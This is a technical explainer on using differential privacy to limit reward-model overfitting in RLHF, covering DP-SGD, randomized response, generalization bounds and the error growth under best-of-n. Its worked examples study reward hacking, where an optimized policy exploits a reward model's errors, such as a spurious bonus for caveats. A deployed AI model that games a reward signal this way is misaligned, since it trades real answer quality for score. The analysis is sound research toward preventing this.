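# Can differential privacy limit overfitting to human preference data?

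## What are reward models, overoptimization and differential privacy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses high scores. The reward model can overfit, which means it picks up accidents of its training data. A language model optimized hard against an overfitted reward model can end up with high scores and worse answers. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation. Computer scientists devised it for databases of personal records, such as hospital admissions, but under some conditions it also limits overfitting.

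### One comparison, from choice to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asked whether the chatbots knew who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the person's choice make up one comparison.

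The record does not include a reason. The person may have wanted the right name or liked the caution. People also often disagree about such choices. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons of summaries at OpenAI and released 64,832 of them. Their hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

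To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response to a prompt x has a hidden quality, the true reward r, and the chance that a person picks response A over response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine the differences between rewards, and the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

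Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed choices probable. With N comparisons, developers minimize the logistic loss

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A comparison contributes 0.69 to the sum when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 0.02 when it leads by 4. The contribution never reaches zero, so widening the lead always lowers the sum a little.

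Developers typically make a reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. If they freeze the other layers, training is an ordinary logistic regression on the features the network computes, of which Meta's LLaMA 7B has 4,096. More often they train the whole network, whose billions of parameters give it ample capacity to memorize the tens of thousands of comparisons it is trained on.

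What comes out is a proxy reward, an estimate of the true one. Developers then use it to improve the policy, which is the language model that answers users. The simplest method is best-of-n: draw n responses from the unmodified model, known as the reference policy, and return the one with the highest proxy reward. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's own parameters so as to maximize

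average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ the reference policy, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses y that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which they had trained the reward model. The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form,

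π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. So the optimized policy is the reference policy reweighted by the proxy reward, and β sets how violently. At β = 1, one extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's weight by 2.7. At β = 0.1 it multiplies it by about 22,000.

### Overoptimization

Suppose only four comparisons in a training set include an answer full of caveats, and people chose that answer all four times because the other one happened to contain a mistake. A flexible reward model can lower its loss by giving caveats a bonus. No other comparisons penalize this bonus, and since the loss never quite reaches zero, the bonus can keep growing as long as training continues.

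Say it settles at 2 points. Of the reference policy's answers, one in 200 is stuffed with caveats; the rest divide evenly between correct and wrong. A wrong answer has a true reward of 0, a correct one 2, and a stuffed one 1, since it is right but tiresome. The reward model scores everything accurately except the stuffed answers, which get 3. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| Responses drawn (n) | Proxy reward | True reward |
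|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.99 | 1.01 |

With four draws, the method works as intended. It nearly always finds a correct answer and seldom draws a stuffed one. With a thousand draws, a stuffed answer will almost certainly appear, and the method always picks a stuffed answer when there is one. As the number of draws grows, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then falls. Overoptimization is the later stage, where more optimization raises the proxy reward but the true reward stalls or falls. In reinforcement learning, lowering β can cause the same problem. In this example, the ideal policy gives stuffed answers about 2% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1.

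Reward hacking roughly means that the policy exploits the reward model's errors. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) measures it by the "hacking gap", the average amount by which the reward model overrates the responses that the procedure selects. A search can favor overrated responses, so errors that hardly matter on typical responses can dominate among the selected ones. In the table, the gap is 0.01 in the top row and 1.98 in the bottom row, although every row uses the same reward model.

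The reward model could also have learned the bonus for caveats from thousands of comparisons, if most annotators favoured cautious-sounding answers whatever their worth. The policy would behave just as badly, but more data of the same kind would not help, because the problem would be whom the developers asked, or what people reward when they choose quickly. Overfitting refers only to the earlier case, in which the bonus came from four comparisons.

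### Differential privacy

A differentially private procedure has to be randomized. Take a training procedure M that turns a dataset into a reward model, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

ε is the privacy budget. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. δ is the small amount by which the bound may be exceeded. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, recommends keeping δ far below one over the number of records. In the example, let S be the set of all reward models that give caveats a large bonus. If training produces a model in S with probability 10%, then at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing a single comparison cannot raise that probability above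 11.1% or lower it below 9%.

Papers use "differ in one record" to mean either that one dataset has an extra record or that one record has different contents. The second definition is about twice as strong for the same ε, as Ponomareva and colleagues point out, so privacy budgets from different papers are not always comparable.

The amount of randomness needed depends on sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the quantity being computed. For a single number, it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale sensitivity/ε. If 1,000 people each state whether they like caveats, swapping one answer shifts the count by at most 1. At ε = 0.1, the noise then has an average size of 10, or one percentage point on the overall share. In a count over just four people, the same noise would hide the answer. Differential privacy looks like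 a cure for overfitting because noise of a fixed size hides patterns that rest on a few records but barely affects those that rest on many.

Three consequences of the definition do most of the work in what researchers build on it.

By the post-processing property, anything computed from a private output without going back to the data is private with the same ε and δ. Cho and Sun (2026) rely on this in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. They train the reward model privately and then run best-of-n with it as often as they like, and the resulting policy has the same guarantee as the reward model. That guarantee covers only the data used to train the reward model. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, also wanted to protect the prompts used during reinforcement learning,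 so they added noise there too.

Under composition, if an analyst runs k procedures on the same data, each with budget ε, the combined results have a budget of at most kε, and their δs also add up. Finer accounting lowers the total budget to roughly ε√k when ε is small, but makes δ somewhat larger. If each procedure uses a separate part of the data, the budgets do not add, and the overall budget is the largest of them. Wu, Inan and colleagues used this to cover their three training stages by giving each stage its own records.

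Group privacy extends the guarantee for one record to k records that change together, but the guarantee is weaker. With δ = 0, the budget becomes kε. The square-root saving from composition does not apply to groups. A positive δ weakens the guarantee further, because δ grows to as much as k × e^(kε) × δ. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues with 20 records at ε = 2, the group's budget is 40 and δ rises from 10⁻²⁴ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

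### Two ways to train privately

Nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move the final parameters of a neural network, so adding noise to the finished model would mean adding enough for the worst case and ruining it. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, put the noise into the training steps instead. Their algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), repeats this loop:

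1. Draw a random sample of the records, each with the same small probability.
2. For every record in the sample, compute its gradient, the direction and distance in which that record alone would move the parameters.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is a chosen multiple of C, and divide by the expected sample size.
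5. Move the parameters by a small step against the result.

An accounting routine tracks how much of the privacy budget the steps use. Both the noise and the accounting depend on clipping, which fixes the sensitivity of the sum at C whatever a record contains. Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but only after averaging them, which does not bound any single record's share. More careful accounting can establish a smaller ε for the same training. For 10,000 steps on 1% samples with noise of 4C and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained a total ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier composition theorem.

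Under the logistic loss, a comparison's gradient is largest when the current scores get it badly wrong, so the loop restrains the comparisons that an overfitted model would fit too closely. Cho and Sun show that if a reward model has a frozen body and its feature vectors have length at most B, each comparison's gradient has length at most 2B. Clipping then rarely distorts the gradients, and most of the damage comes from the noise. The paper finds no such bound when developers skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, as in direct preference optimization, because the gradient of a log-probability can be arbitrarily large.

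Randomized response is older and simpler, a survey technique from the 1960s for questions that people would rather not answer. A computer flips each stated preference with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before any training. This gives the label ε-differential privacy because a reported "A" has probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) if the person chose A and 1/(1 + e^ε) if the person chose B, and the ratio of the two is e^ε. At ε = 1 the computer flips about 27% of the labels. At ε = 0.1 it flips 47.5%, which is close to replacing the data with coin tosses. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that at ε = 8 the true answer is reported with probability 0.9996646, or about one flip in 3,000. That gives very little privacy and probably would not do much to restrain a reward model.

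The developer knows the flip probability and can correct for it. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry probability in the loss with a mixture: the probability of the recorded choice times the probability of no flip, plus the probability of the opposite choice times the probability of a flip. This removes the bias the flips would cause, but it cannot restore the lost information. In the paper's analysis, N comparisons with random flips are equivalent to N × ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² comparisons without them. For a dataset the size of the one Stiennon and colleagues released, that is about 13,800 comparisons at ε = 1 and about 160 at ε = 0.1.

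### What counts as one record

A privacy budget means little without a definition of what it protects. Randomized response protects only the label and treats the prompt and responses as public, which suits paid annotators who judge texts supplied to them. Cho and Sun object that in a deployed product the prompt may be the sensitive part, as when a software engineer describes early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. They protect the whole comparison, as does DP-SGD in its basic form. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) uses both mechanisms in one pipeline, with randomized response for labels and DP-SGD for records.

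Differential privacy can also protect a whole prompt instead of a single comparison. Someone who ranks four responses to one prompt produces six comparisons, and anything odd about that prompt affects all six. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects prompts in a related setting, where an automatic checker rather than a person supplies the reward.

The largest unit of privacy in common use is everything that one annotator supplied. Group privacy converts a guarantee for each comparison into one for each annotator. If a developer trains with ε = 0.1 per comparison and δ = 0, which Ponomareva and colleagues would class as strong protection, the ε for an annotator who contributed 100 comparisons is 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the factor e^ε rises from 1.11 to about 22,000. They consider an ε of 10 the upper limit of what is reasonable for privacy, but it barely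 limits influence, since an outcome with a probability of one in 20,000 without that annotator's choices could become a near certainty with them. A positive δ weakens the guarantee further. The same conversion multiplies δ by about 2.2 million, so a δ of 10⁻⁶ per comparison rises above 1 and the guarantee becomes meaningless.

To protect annotators rather than single comparisons, a developer can cap how many comparisons each annotator may contribute, or clip and add noise per annotator. Either choice means less data or lower accuracy. For limiting overfitting, the right unit to protect depends on whether the accidental patterns in the data come from single comparisons, such as a misclick, or from an annotator's habits, such as a preference for bullet points that may affect a hundred comparisons.

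*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives the reason to hope that differential privacy could limit overoptimization: "stable algorithms cannot overfit". An algorithm is stable if replacing one training record changes its result little. Differential privacy is a strong form of stability, and theorems use it to bound overfitting. In the invented example, four comparisons at ε = 0.1 each have a joint budget of 0.4, so reversing all four choices changes the probability of a reward model with a large bonus for caveats by a factor of 1.5 at most. If thousands of annotators had preferred caveats, the joint budget would be in the hundreds, and the reward model could keep the full bonus. For quirks that come from only a few comparisons, the hypothesis to be tested is that the reward model cannot memorize them for the policy to exploit if no single comparison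 can matter much.

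## What does differential privacy guarantee about generalization?

Differential privacy limits a model's generalization gap, which is its performance on the training data minus its performance on new data from the same source. For example, a reward model that ranks 95% of its training comparisons correctly but only 70% of new ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. A large gap is the usual sign of overfitting.

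### Swapping one comparison

Each comparison has a loss between 0 and 1. Most simply, the loss is 1 when the reward model scores the rejected response higher and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the share of comparisons the model gets wrong. A developer draws a set D of n comparisons independently from one source and trains on it with an (ε, δ)-private procedure M. Let T be the expected loss on the training comparisons and F the expected loss on a fresh one. Both expectations average over the random draw of D and the randomness in training.

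1. Pick a training comparison c and draw a fresh comparison c′ from the same source. Let D′ be the dataset with c′ in place of c.
2. D and D′ differ in one record, so the privacy definition covers every event, including the event that the trained model's loss on c exceeds some threshold t. Its probability under M(D) is at most e^ε times its probability under M(D′), plus δ.
3. Integrate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which turns these probabilities into expected losses. The expected loss of M(D) on c is at most e^ε times the expected loss of M(D′) on c, plus δ.
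4. The comparison c played no part in producing M(D′). For that model it is simply one more independent draw from the source, so the expected loss of M(D′) on c is F.
5. Average over the choice of c to get T ≤ e^ε F + δ. Exchanging D and D′ in steps 2 and 3 gives F ≤ e^ε T + δ.

Since T is at most 1, the difference F − T is at most e^ε − 1 + δ, and the same limit holds for T − F. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, give this proof as a warm-up and trace the idea to the computer scientist Frank McSherry, in 2008 or earlier. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, call it folklore.

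When the training loss is low, F ≤ e^ε T + δ is a much stronger bound than the one obtained by rounding T up to 1. With 10% training error, ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the expected error on fresh comparisons is at most 27%. Under pure privacy (δ = 0), F must be zero if T is zero. A purely private procedure therefore can't fit its training data perfectly unless it also predicts new choices perfectly, and people's choices are too unpredictable for that.

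The additive bound also has some slack. Let p be the probability of an event under M(D) and q its probability under M(D′), with δ = 0. Privacy gives p ≤ e^ε q. Applied to the opposite event, with the datasets exchanged, it gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p). Adding the two inequalities and solving for the difference gives

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

The right-hand side never exceeds ε/2. If the records are independent and the loss is between 0 and 1, pure ε-privacy also limits the expected gap to ε/2. A positive δ raises this limit by at most δ.

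| ε | Basic bound, e^ε − 1 | Sharper bound, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | Gap of a private lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.245 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.462 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.9993 | 0.491 |

Two numbers from 0 to 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the basic bound gives no information at ε = 1. The sharper bound gives almost none, because random guessing misranks only half of all comparisons.

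The last column comes from a deliberately bad reward model, a table with one entry for every possible pair of responses. Each entry records which response is preferred. For pairs outside the training data, the entry is chosen by a coin toss. For a pair in the training data, the entry matches the person's choice with probability 1 − e^(−ε/2)/2 and is the opposite otherwise. Swapping one training comparison for another changes the probabilities for two entries, each by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the whole table is ε-private. If people's choices are also coin tosses, the table gets 50% of fresh comparisons wrong, but only 30% of its training comparisons at ε = 1 and 0.9% at ε = 8. Privacy at ε = 8 therefore permits almost complete memorization. At small ε, the table's gap is about ε/4, half the sharper bound, so no general bound can be much better.

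The values in the table don't depend on the number of comparisons, so the lookup model overfits by the same amount with a thousand comparisons as with ten million. Ordinary training procedures tend to generalize better with more data, but privacy at a fixed ε doesn't guarantee that improvement. To guarantee a smaller gap as the dataset grows, the developer also has to lower ε.

In the proof, ε refers to changing a record's contents, so a developer whose ε refers to adding or removing a record must double it first. This raises the sharper bound at ε = 0.1 from 0.050 to 0.100. The proof also doesn't cover the logistic loss used in training, because that loss has no upper limit. If the developer caps the difference between two scores at 4, the proof applies, but the loss varies over an interval of length 4, so each additive bound is four times as large.

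### From the average to a single run

These bounds limit the average gap over many hypothetical runs, in each of which the developer collects new data and trains again. An average gap of 0.05 could come from a gap of 0.5 in one run out of ten and no gap in the others. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average. A developer has one dataset and usually one final reward model, and so needs to know how likely a large gap is in a single run.

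Dwork and colleagues were the first to prove that it is unlikely. They compare the average loss on the training set with the average on an imaginary second dataset, and show that pure privacy inflates the kth power of that average, in expectation, by a factor of at most e^(kε). High powers magnify rare large values, so this rules out all but very rare large gaps. With δ = 0, the gap exceeds τ with probability at most β, provided that

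ε ≤ τ/2 and n ≥ 12 ln(4/β)/τ²

For δ > 0, the conditions become ε ≤ τ/4, n ≥ 48 ln(4/β)/τ² and δ = e^(−4 ln(8/β)/τ). The condition on δ is severe, since a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability requires δ to be about 10⁻⁸⁸.

Bassily and colleagues removed this obstacle with a thought experiment involving a procedure called a monitor. Suppose a private training procedure overfits badly one time in twenty. If it is run on 20 independent datasets, the chance of at least one bad run is 64%. The monitor picks a run with a large gap. Changing a single comparison affects only one run, so the 20 runs together are as private as each of them. Picking the bad run uses the data again, but the monitor can do this privately, which adds another ε to the privacy loss. The monitor is therefore private too, so the expected gap of the run it picks must be small, which contradicts the assumption that it usually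 finds a large one. Under the resulting theorem, the gap reaches 18ε with probability less than δ/ε when ε is below 1/3, δ is below ε/4 and n ≥ ln(4ε/δ)/ε².

The dependence on δ, which is roughly the chance that the protection fails altogether, can't be improved much. Bassily and colleagues describe a procedure that splits the data into ten blocks and publishes each block with probability δ, which satisfies the privacy definition with ε = 0. Yet with probability at least 5δ it publishes a tenth of the data, and anyone can then name a property that a tenth of the training records have and practically no fresh record has.

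The factor of 18 is a heavy price for the monitor. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 1.8, which is useless. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, avoid it with a different thought experiment. The developer publishes the reward model together with a slightly noisy figure for its training loss. Then imagine that someone redraws the entire dataset from all the datasets that could have led to this output, each weighted by its probability. The redrawn dataset and the output fit together exactly as the original pair did, so if the published figure usually matches the real dataset, it usually matches the redrawn one too. A figure fixed in advance can only do that if it lies close to the average over all the redrawn datasets. Privacy, in turn, keeps that average within about e^ε − 1 of the true loss. If the published figure is within α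 of the training loss except with probability β, then for any positive c and d it is within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the true loss, except with probability β/c + δ/d.

Putting the same target into each theorem, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, shows how they differ:

| Theorem | ε | δ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues, pure privacy | 0.05 | 0 | 5,259 |
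| Dwork and colleagues, δ > 0 | 0.025 | 10⁻⁸⁸ | 21,034 |
| Bassily and colleagues | 0.0056 | 0.00028 | about 142,000 |
| Jung and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.00012 | about 52,000 |

The last row assumes that the developer uses a further 0.008 of privacy budget to publish the training loss, and it relies on one convenient choice of c and d. Of the three rows with positive δ, it is the only one whose conditions a developer could realistically meet with a dataset the size of Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons. DP-SGD always has a positive δ because it adds Gaussian noise.

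All four rows require an ε of 0.05 or less, though Ponomareva and colleagues accept values up to 10 as reasonable for privacy. A developer who only wants to know how well one finished reward model predicts choices can find out much more easily. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, testing the model on 185 comparisons kept out of training gives the same assurance without added noise. The theorems are useful when the developer wants to keep using the same data.

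### Questions chosen after seeing the model

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a question chosen before looking at the data. The chance that the average over n records misses the true value by more than τ is then at most 2e^(−2τ²n). The inequality no longer applies when the data influenced the choice of question. For example, a developer might train a reward model, notice that it gives higher scores to responses with caveats, and go back to the training comparisons to check whether people prefer caveats. If the model learned this from a chance pattern in those comparisons, the same pattern will mislead the developer.

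Smith describes a simple case in which this goes wrong. An analyst has n records with random yes/no features and a random label, so no feature actually predicts the label. The analyst measures how well each feature predicts the label in these records, keeps those that are right more than 50% of the time, and combines their predictions by a vote. On the same data, the vote appears to be right 55% of the time if there are about n/10 features, and 67% of the time if there are about n. On new data it is right half the time. The vote looks better on the original data because the analyst used the same records to select the features and to test the vote.

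Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so its guarantee holds even when the developer chooses a question after seeing the reward model. The training procedure and the developer together form one computation that takes in comparisons and outputs a question. If the private reward model is the developer's only contact with the data, the question is private with the same ε and δ. The replace-one proof and the high-probability theorems of Dwork and colleagues and Bassily and colleagues apply to any bounded question that a private procedure produces, so they cover this one regardless of how the developer chose it. For pure privacy (δ = 0), Dwork and colleagues also prove a result that isn't limited to averages. If every event on some list is very unlikely for a random dataset, the event that a private output selects from the list is still unlikely. In a follow-up, *Generalization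 in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the same six researchers note that for δ > 0 the strong results known at the time covered only functions with a bounded range.

The guarantee covers choices a developer makes using the preference data only if those choices are also made with differential privacy. A developer who has browsed the raw comparisons, or who tried ten learning rates and kept the one that scored best on those comparisons, has used the data outside the privacy budget. The same reasoning lies behind test sets that researchers can safely reuse.

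An additive bound of 0.05 on the whole average does not limit the error on rare patterns. The four comparisons that taught the invented reward model to like caveats would make up 0.006% of a dataset like Stiennon and colleagues', so the bound would hold whatever the error on them. The multiplicative inequality F ≤ e^ε T + δ is more useful for rare patterns if we count the loss only on comparisons that involve an answer full of caveats and set it to zero elsewhere. With pure privacy at ε = 0.1, the expected loss on fresh comparisons of this kind is then at most 1.105 times the expected loss on the training ones, however rare they are. With a positive δ, this helps only if δ is well below the frequency of the pattern, as δ = 10⁻⁵ just about would be in this example.

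### How much a private model can reveal about its data

We can also understand the guarantee by measuring how much information the reward model carries about the comparisons used to train it. The mutual information between the dataset and the model is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. It is zero if the training procedure doesn't use the data.

Pure privacy limits it directly. Changing one record shifts the distribution of trained models by a KL divergence of at most ε × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is no more than ε²/2. If the records are independent, these contributions add up, so the mutual information is at most nε²/2 (in nats, units of 1.44 bits). In the other direction, Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a difference in probabilities, limits the expected gap for a loss between 0 and 1:

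gap ≤ √(mutual information/(2n))

Substituting nε²/2 under the square root gives √(ε²/4) = ε/2. The direct argument, a separate derivation, gave the same constant.

For 64,832 comparisons at ε = 0.1, the limit on the mutual information is 324 nats, or 468 bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per comparison. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 112 billion bits. The privacy budget therefore tightly limits what a model can memorize, whatever its size, even when the parameter count is too large to give a useful limit.

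Mutual information is an average, so it gives only weak bounds for single runs. In Smith's survey, a limit of k bits gives a gap of order √(k/(nβ)) with probability 1 − β, so going from 95% to 99.95% confidence makes the bound ten times larger. Approximate max-information is a stricter measure that bounds the leak in nearly every run. If a model leaks k bits by this measure, choosing a question after seeing the model makes an unlikely coincidence at most 2^k times likelier, apart from a small failure probability. For a question fixed in advance, a gap of 0.1 on 64,832 comparisons has a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁸⁷⁰. A leak of 500 bits raises that bound to 2⁻¹³⁷⁰, which is still negligible.

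Smith reports that (ε, δ)-private procedures have a max-information of order ε²n when the records are independent. This result extends the protection for δ > 0 beyond averages to general statistical tests, but with a failure probability of order n√(δ/ε). Ignoring constants, keeping that probability below 5% with 64,832 comparisons and ε = 0.1 would require a δ of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

### Is privacy more than generalization needs?

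Differential privacy is a stricter condition than a small generalization gap requires. Uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff studied in 2002, is weaker. A procedure is γ-uniformly stable if replacing any one training record changes the model's loss on any record by at most γ. Steps 1, 4 and 5 of the proof then limit the expected gap to γ. A private procedure is uniformly stable in expectation, with γ = e^ε − 1 + δ, but a uniformly stable procedure need not be private, because it can be deterministic. Some forms of preference learning are uniformly stable without added noise.

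Uniform stability does not protect against questions chosen after seeing the model. A stable training procedure could also write the entire training set into the twentieth decimal place of the model's parameters. The scores would hardly change, so the procedure would remain stable and its generalization gap small. But anyone who read those digits could recover the training set and ask a question whose answer is "yes" for every training record and "no" for almost everything else. *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization* (Ligett and Shenfeld, 2020) uses a similar example to explain why ordinary generalization guarantees fail when the analyst can choose new questions in response to earlier answers.

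They then identify a condition that is just strong enough. Pick a training comparison at random. Before anyone sees the output, its distribution is that of the source. Once the output r is known, some comparisons become likelier and others less likely. The stability loss of r is the statistical distance between these two distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of comparisons. A procedure is (ε, δ)-locally statistically stable if, for every set R of outputs,

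P(R) × (average stability loss within R − ε) ≤ δ

In practice this makes very revealing outputs rare: those with a stability loss above 2ε have a total probability below δ/ε.

Ligett and Shenfeld prove that local statistical stability, together with answers that are accurate on the sample, makes the answers accurate for the source as well. They also prove that it is necessary. If some output shifts the distribution a lot, an analyst can ask how many records belong to the set that the output made likelier. The answer for the training data and the answer for the source then differ widely, and no single reply can be close to both. (The necessity proof uses one more question than the sufficiency proof, so the match is not quite perfect.)

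For independent records, differential privacy implies local statistical stability, but local statistical stability doesn't imply differential privacy. For example, a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen training comparison word for word seriously violates the privacy of the person concerned, but it causes negligible overfitting because one exposed record out of n shifts the distribution by at most 1/n. Differential privacy is therefore a stronger condition than necessary for a developer who only cares about overfitting. Local statistical stability is hard to use, however, because its definition refers to the distribution of the source, which the developer doesn't know. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure alone, so a developer can establish it without knowing anything about where the data came from. The working examples that Ligett and Shenfeld point to, Laplace and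 Gaussian noise, both come from the privacy literature.

### Comparisons that are not independent

Step 4 of the proof depends on independence, and preference data often violate it. In a ranking of responses A, B, C and D, three of the six comparisons follow from the other three. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If the comparison of A and C is replaced with a fresh one, the other five are still in the training set and imply the result of the removed comparison, so it isn't really new to the model. The argument then bounds the difference between performance on a training comparison and on a left-out comparison from the same ranking, which is a poor guide to performance on new prompts.

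The remedy is to treat the whole ranking as one record and apply group privacy. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1 per comparison, a ranking of four items has six comparisons and a budget of 0.6, which raises the sharper bound on the expected gap from 0.050 to 0.291. For an annotator with 100 comparisons, the budget is 10 and the bound is 0.9999.

Differential privacy for each comparison gives much weaker protection against overfitting to an annotator who contributed many comparisons. Suppose one annotator wrote all 100 gardening prompts and chose the answer with bullet points every time. A training procedure can count how often bullet points win on gardening prompts, add Laplace noise with an average size of 10, and give bullet points a bonus on those prompts if the noisy count exceeds 75. This step satisfies ε = 0.1 per comparison, yet it awards the bonus in 96% of runs, even though gardeners in general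 may not prefer bullet points.

Label privacy does not prevent a model from overfitting to the prompts and responses. Consider a reward model that favours the longer answer on every prompt in the training set and the shorter answer on all others. It uses no preference labels, so it satisfies label privacy with ε = 0. If people always prefer the longer answer, its error rate is 0% on the training set and 100% on new prompts. Nobody would build this model, but it shows that label privacy alone cannot guarantee generalization to new prompts. When developers use randomized response, the replace-one proof covers new choices about the old prompts and responses, but not new prompts.

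Even with independent records and full privacy, the guarantee only covers fresh data from the same source as the training data. A bias that the annotators share, such as a preference for cautious-sounding answers, appears in both, so the gap between performance on the training data and on fresh data stays small even if the model learns the bias.

A small gap doesn't make a good reward model, either. A procedure that ignores its data and assigns random scores has ε = 0 and an expected gap of zero, but it misranks half of all comparisons in both the training data and fresh data. Bassily and colleagues point out that their theorem limits the difference between the training loss and the loss on fresh data, whether or not the loss is low. In the private lookup table, lowering ε from 8 to 0.1 cuts the gap from 0.491 to 0.024, but only because the training error rises from 0.9% to 47.6%. The error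 on fresh comparisons stays at 50%.

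## Does the guarantee survive when a policy is optimized against the reward model?

The bounds on the generalization gap compare the reward model's performance on training data with its performance on fresh data from the same source. Optimizing a policy against the reward model is meant to change the policy's responses, so they no longer come from that source. Differential privacy therefore guarantees little about the reward model's accuracy on those responses, although the policy stays private with respect to the comparisons however hard the developer optimizes it.

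The guarantee extends to the policy by post-processing, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning use only the reward model's scores. In the invented example of the reward model that gives caveats higher scores, the cap on the four comparisons' influence holds for the final policy whether the developer draws four responses or a million. The guarantee no longer holds for the policy if the developer also uses the comparisons in another way, such as fine-tuning the policy first on the responses people preferred or choosing n by checking results against the training comparisons.

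The second claim fails in the same example. The reward model is nearly accurate with one draw, but it overrates the selected responses by about 2 points with a thousand draws.

### How far the error can grow

Let e(x, y) be the proxy reward minus the true reward, with the zero point set so that e averages zero under the reference policy. To find the average size of the error under the optimized policy π, reweight the reference policy π₀ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

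average of |e| under π = average under π₀ of (π/π₀) × |e|

≤ √(average under π₀ of (π/π₀)²) × √(average under π₀ of e²)

The quantity under the first root is the coverage coefficient, C. It is 1 if the two policies agree and becomes large when the new policy favours responses that the reference policy seldom gives. The second root is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) base their analysis of response selection in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* on this inequality and prove that, in general, no selection method can avoid depending on coverage.

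For best-of-n, C = n²/(2n − 1) when responses cannot tie. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses with a lower proxy reward than a given response. Best-of-n selects that response if the other n − 1 draws all rank below it, so its probability is multiplied by n × u^(n−1). Squaring this factor and averaging over u gives the formula for C. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the equivalent formula for the chi-squared divergence, which equals C − 1, and shows that it remains an upper bound when responses can tie.

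With 64 draws, C is 64²/127, or about 32, and its square root is 5.7. A reward model with an error of 0.35 on ordinary responses can therefore have an average error of 2.0 on the responses that best-of-64 selects.

| Responses drawn (n) | Coverage coefficient | Largest average error, starting from 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 7.8 |

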